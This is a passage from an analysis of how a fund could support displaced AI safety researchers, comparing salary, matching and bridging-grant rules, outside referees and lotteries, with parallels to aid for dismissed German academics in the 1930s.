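| Half salary with a matching host | $150,000 | 40 | 80 | 960 |
| Four-month bridging grant | $50,000 | 120 | 0 | 480 |

Full salaries and bridging grants each pay for 480 months of work. Matching doubles this because hosts add $6 million. The table leaves out visas, computing and the fund's own staff, so the real numbers would be lower under every rule.

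If the fund pays full salaries, it has to refuse five out of six applicants and can't spread the risk of choosing badly. It would be tempted to pick the 20 best-known people, many of whom would have found posts anyway. Under the half-salary rule, hosts do much of the choosing. If they agree to take only 25 people, $2.25 million goes unspent while 95 applicants get nothing. With bridging grants, the fund doesn't have to choose among applicants at first, but everyone's money runs out in the same month. If 60 people are still looking for work by then, the fund has nothing left for them.

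The number of people helped is a poor guide to which rule works best, because the funder presumably wants to know how many stayed in safety research because of the grant. Suppose 10 of the 20 recipients of full salaries did. Matching would do as well if one recipient in four stayed because of the grant, and bridging grants would if one in twelve did. One in twelve seems achievable among young researchers with little savings. It might not be among people who lost the right to work in the country, since four months is not long to find a job, a sponsor and a visa.

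A mixed plan would probably be better than any one of the three. The fund could give four-month grants to the 60 people with the least money or the nearest visa deadlines, which would cost $3 million, and keep the other $3 million to pay half the salaries of 20 people whose hosts would pay the other half. At least 40 of the 120 would still get nothing. But the fund could choose the 20 after the first week, when it knew more about who could find a host without help.

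### Referees from outside the circle

Any of these rules could favor the well connected. Among the dismissed German academics, connections seem to have mattered most in fields where outsiders found work hard to judge. AI safety may be one of these, because the field is small and some of its research is never shared outside the company that paid for it. But much of the research is public and in English, so an outsider can often read the papers and run the code.

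The fund could send each application to two referees who have never worked with the applicant, written a paper with them or shared an employer with them in the past four years. The census of German academics used a similar window. At a hypothetical $500 each, the 240 reviews for 120 applications would cost $120,000, or 2 percent of the budget.

Two referees are better than one because a single referee's taste can decide a case. The Council took that risk when it relied on W. W. Buckland's opinion of scholars of Roman law. If the two referees disagree strongly, a third could read the application.

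Outside referees have their own faults. A machine learning professor may think AI safety is a waste of time, or may not know which of its problems are hard. Outside referees also can't see confidential work, and the fund should never ask for it, given that OpenAI says it fired three people over sensitive information. Letters from former colleagues would therefore still be useful. But the fund could ask all referees to compare the applicant with named peers, as Courant did for Gábor Szegö, and not mark anyone down for lacking a famous referee.

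Some applications would be too close to rank. The fund could draw lots among these for the last few places, then compare what the winners and losers were doing two years later. Nobody seems to have made such a comparison for the grants of the 1930s.
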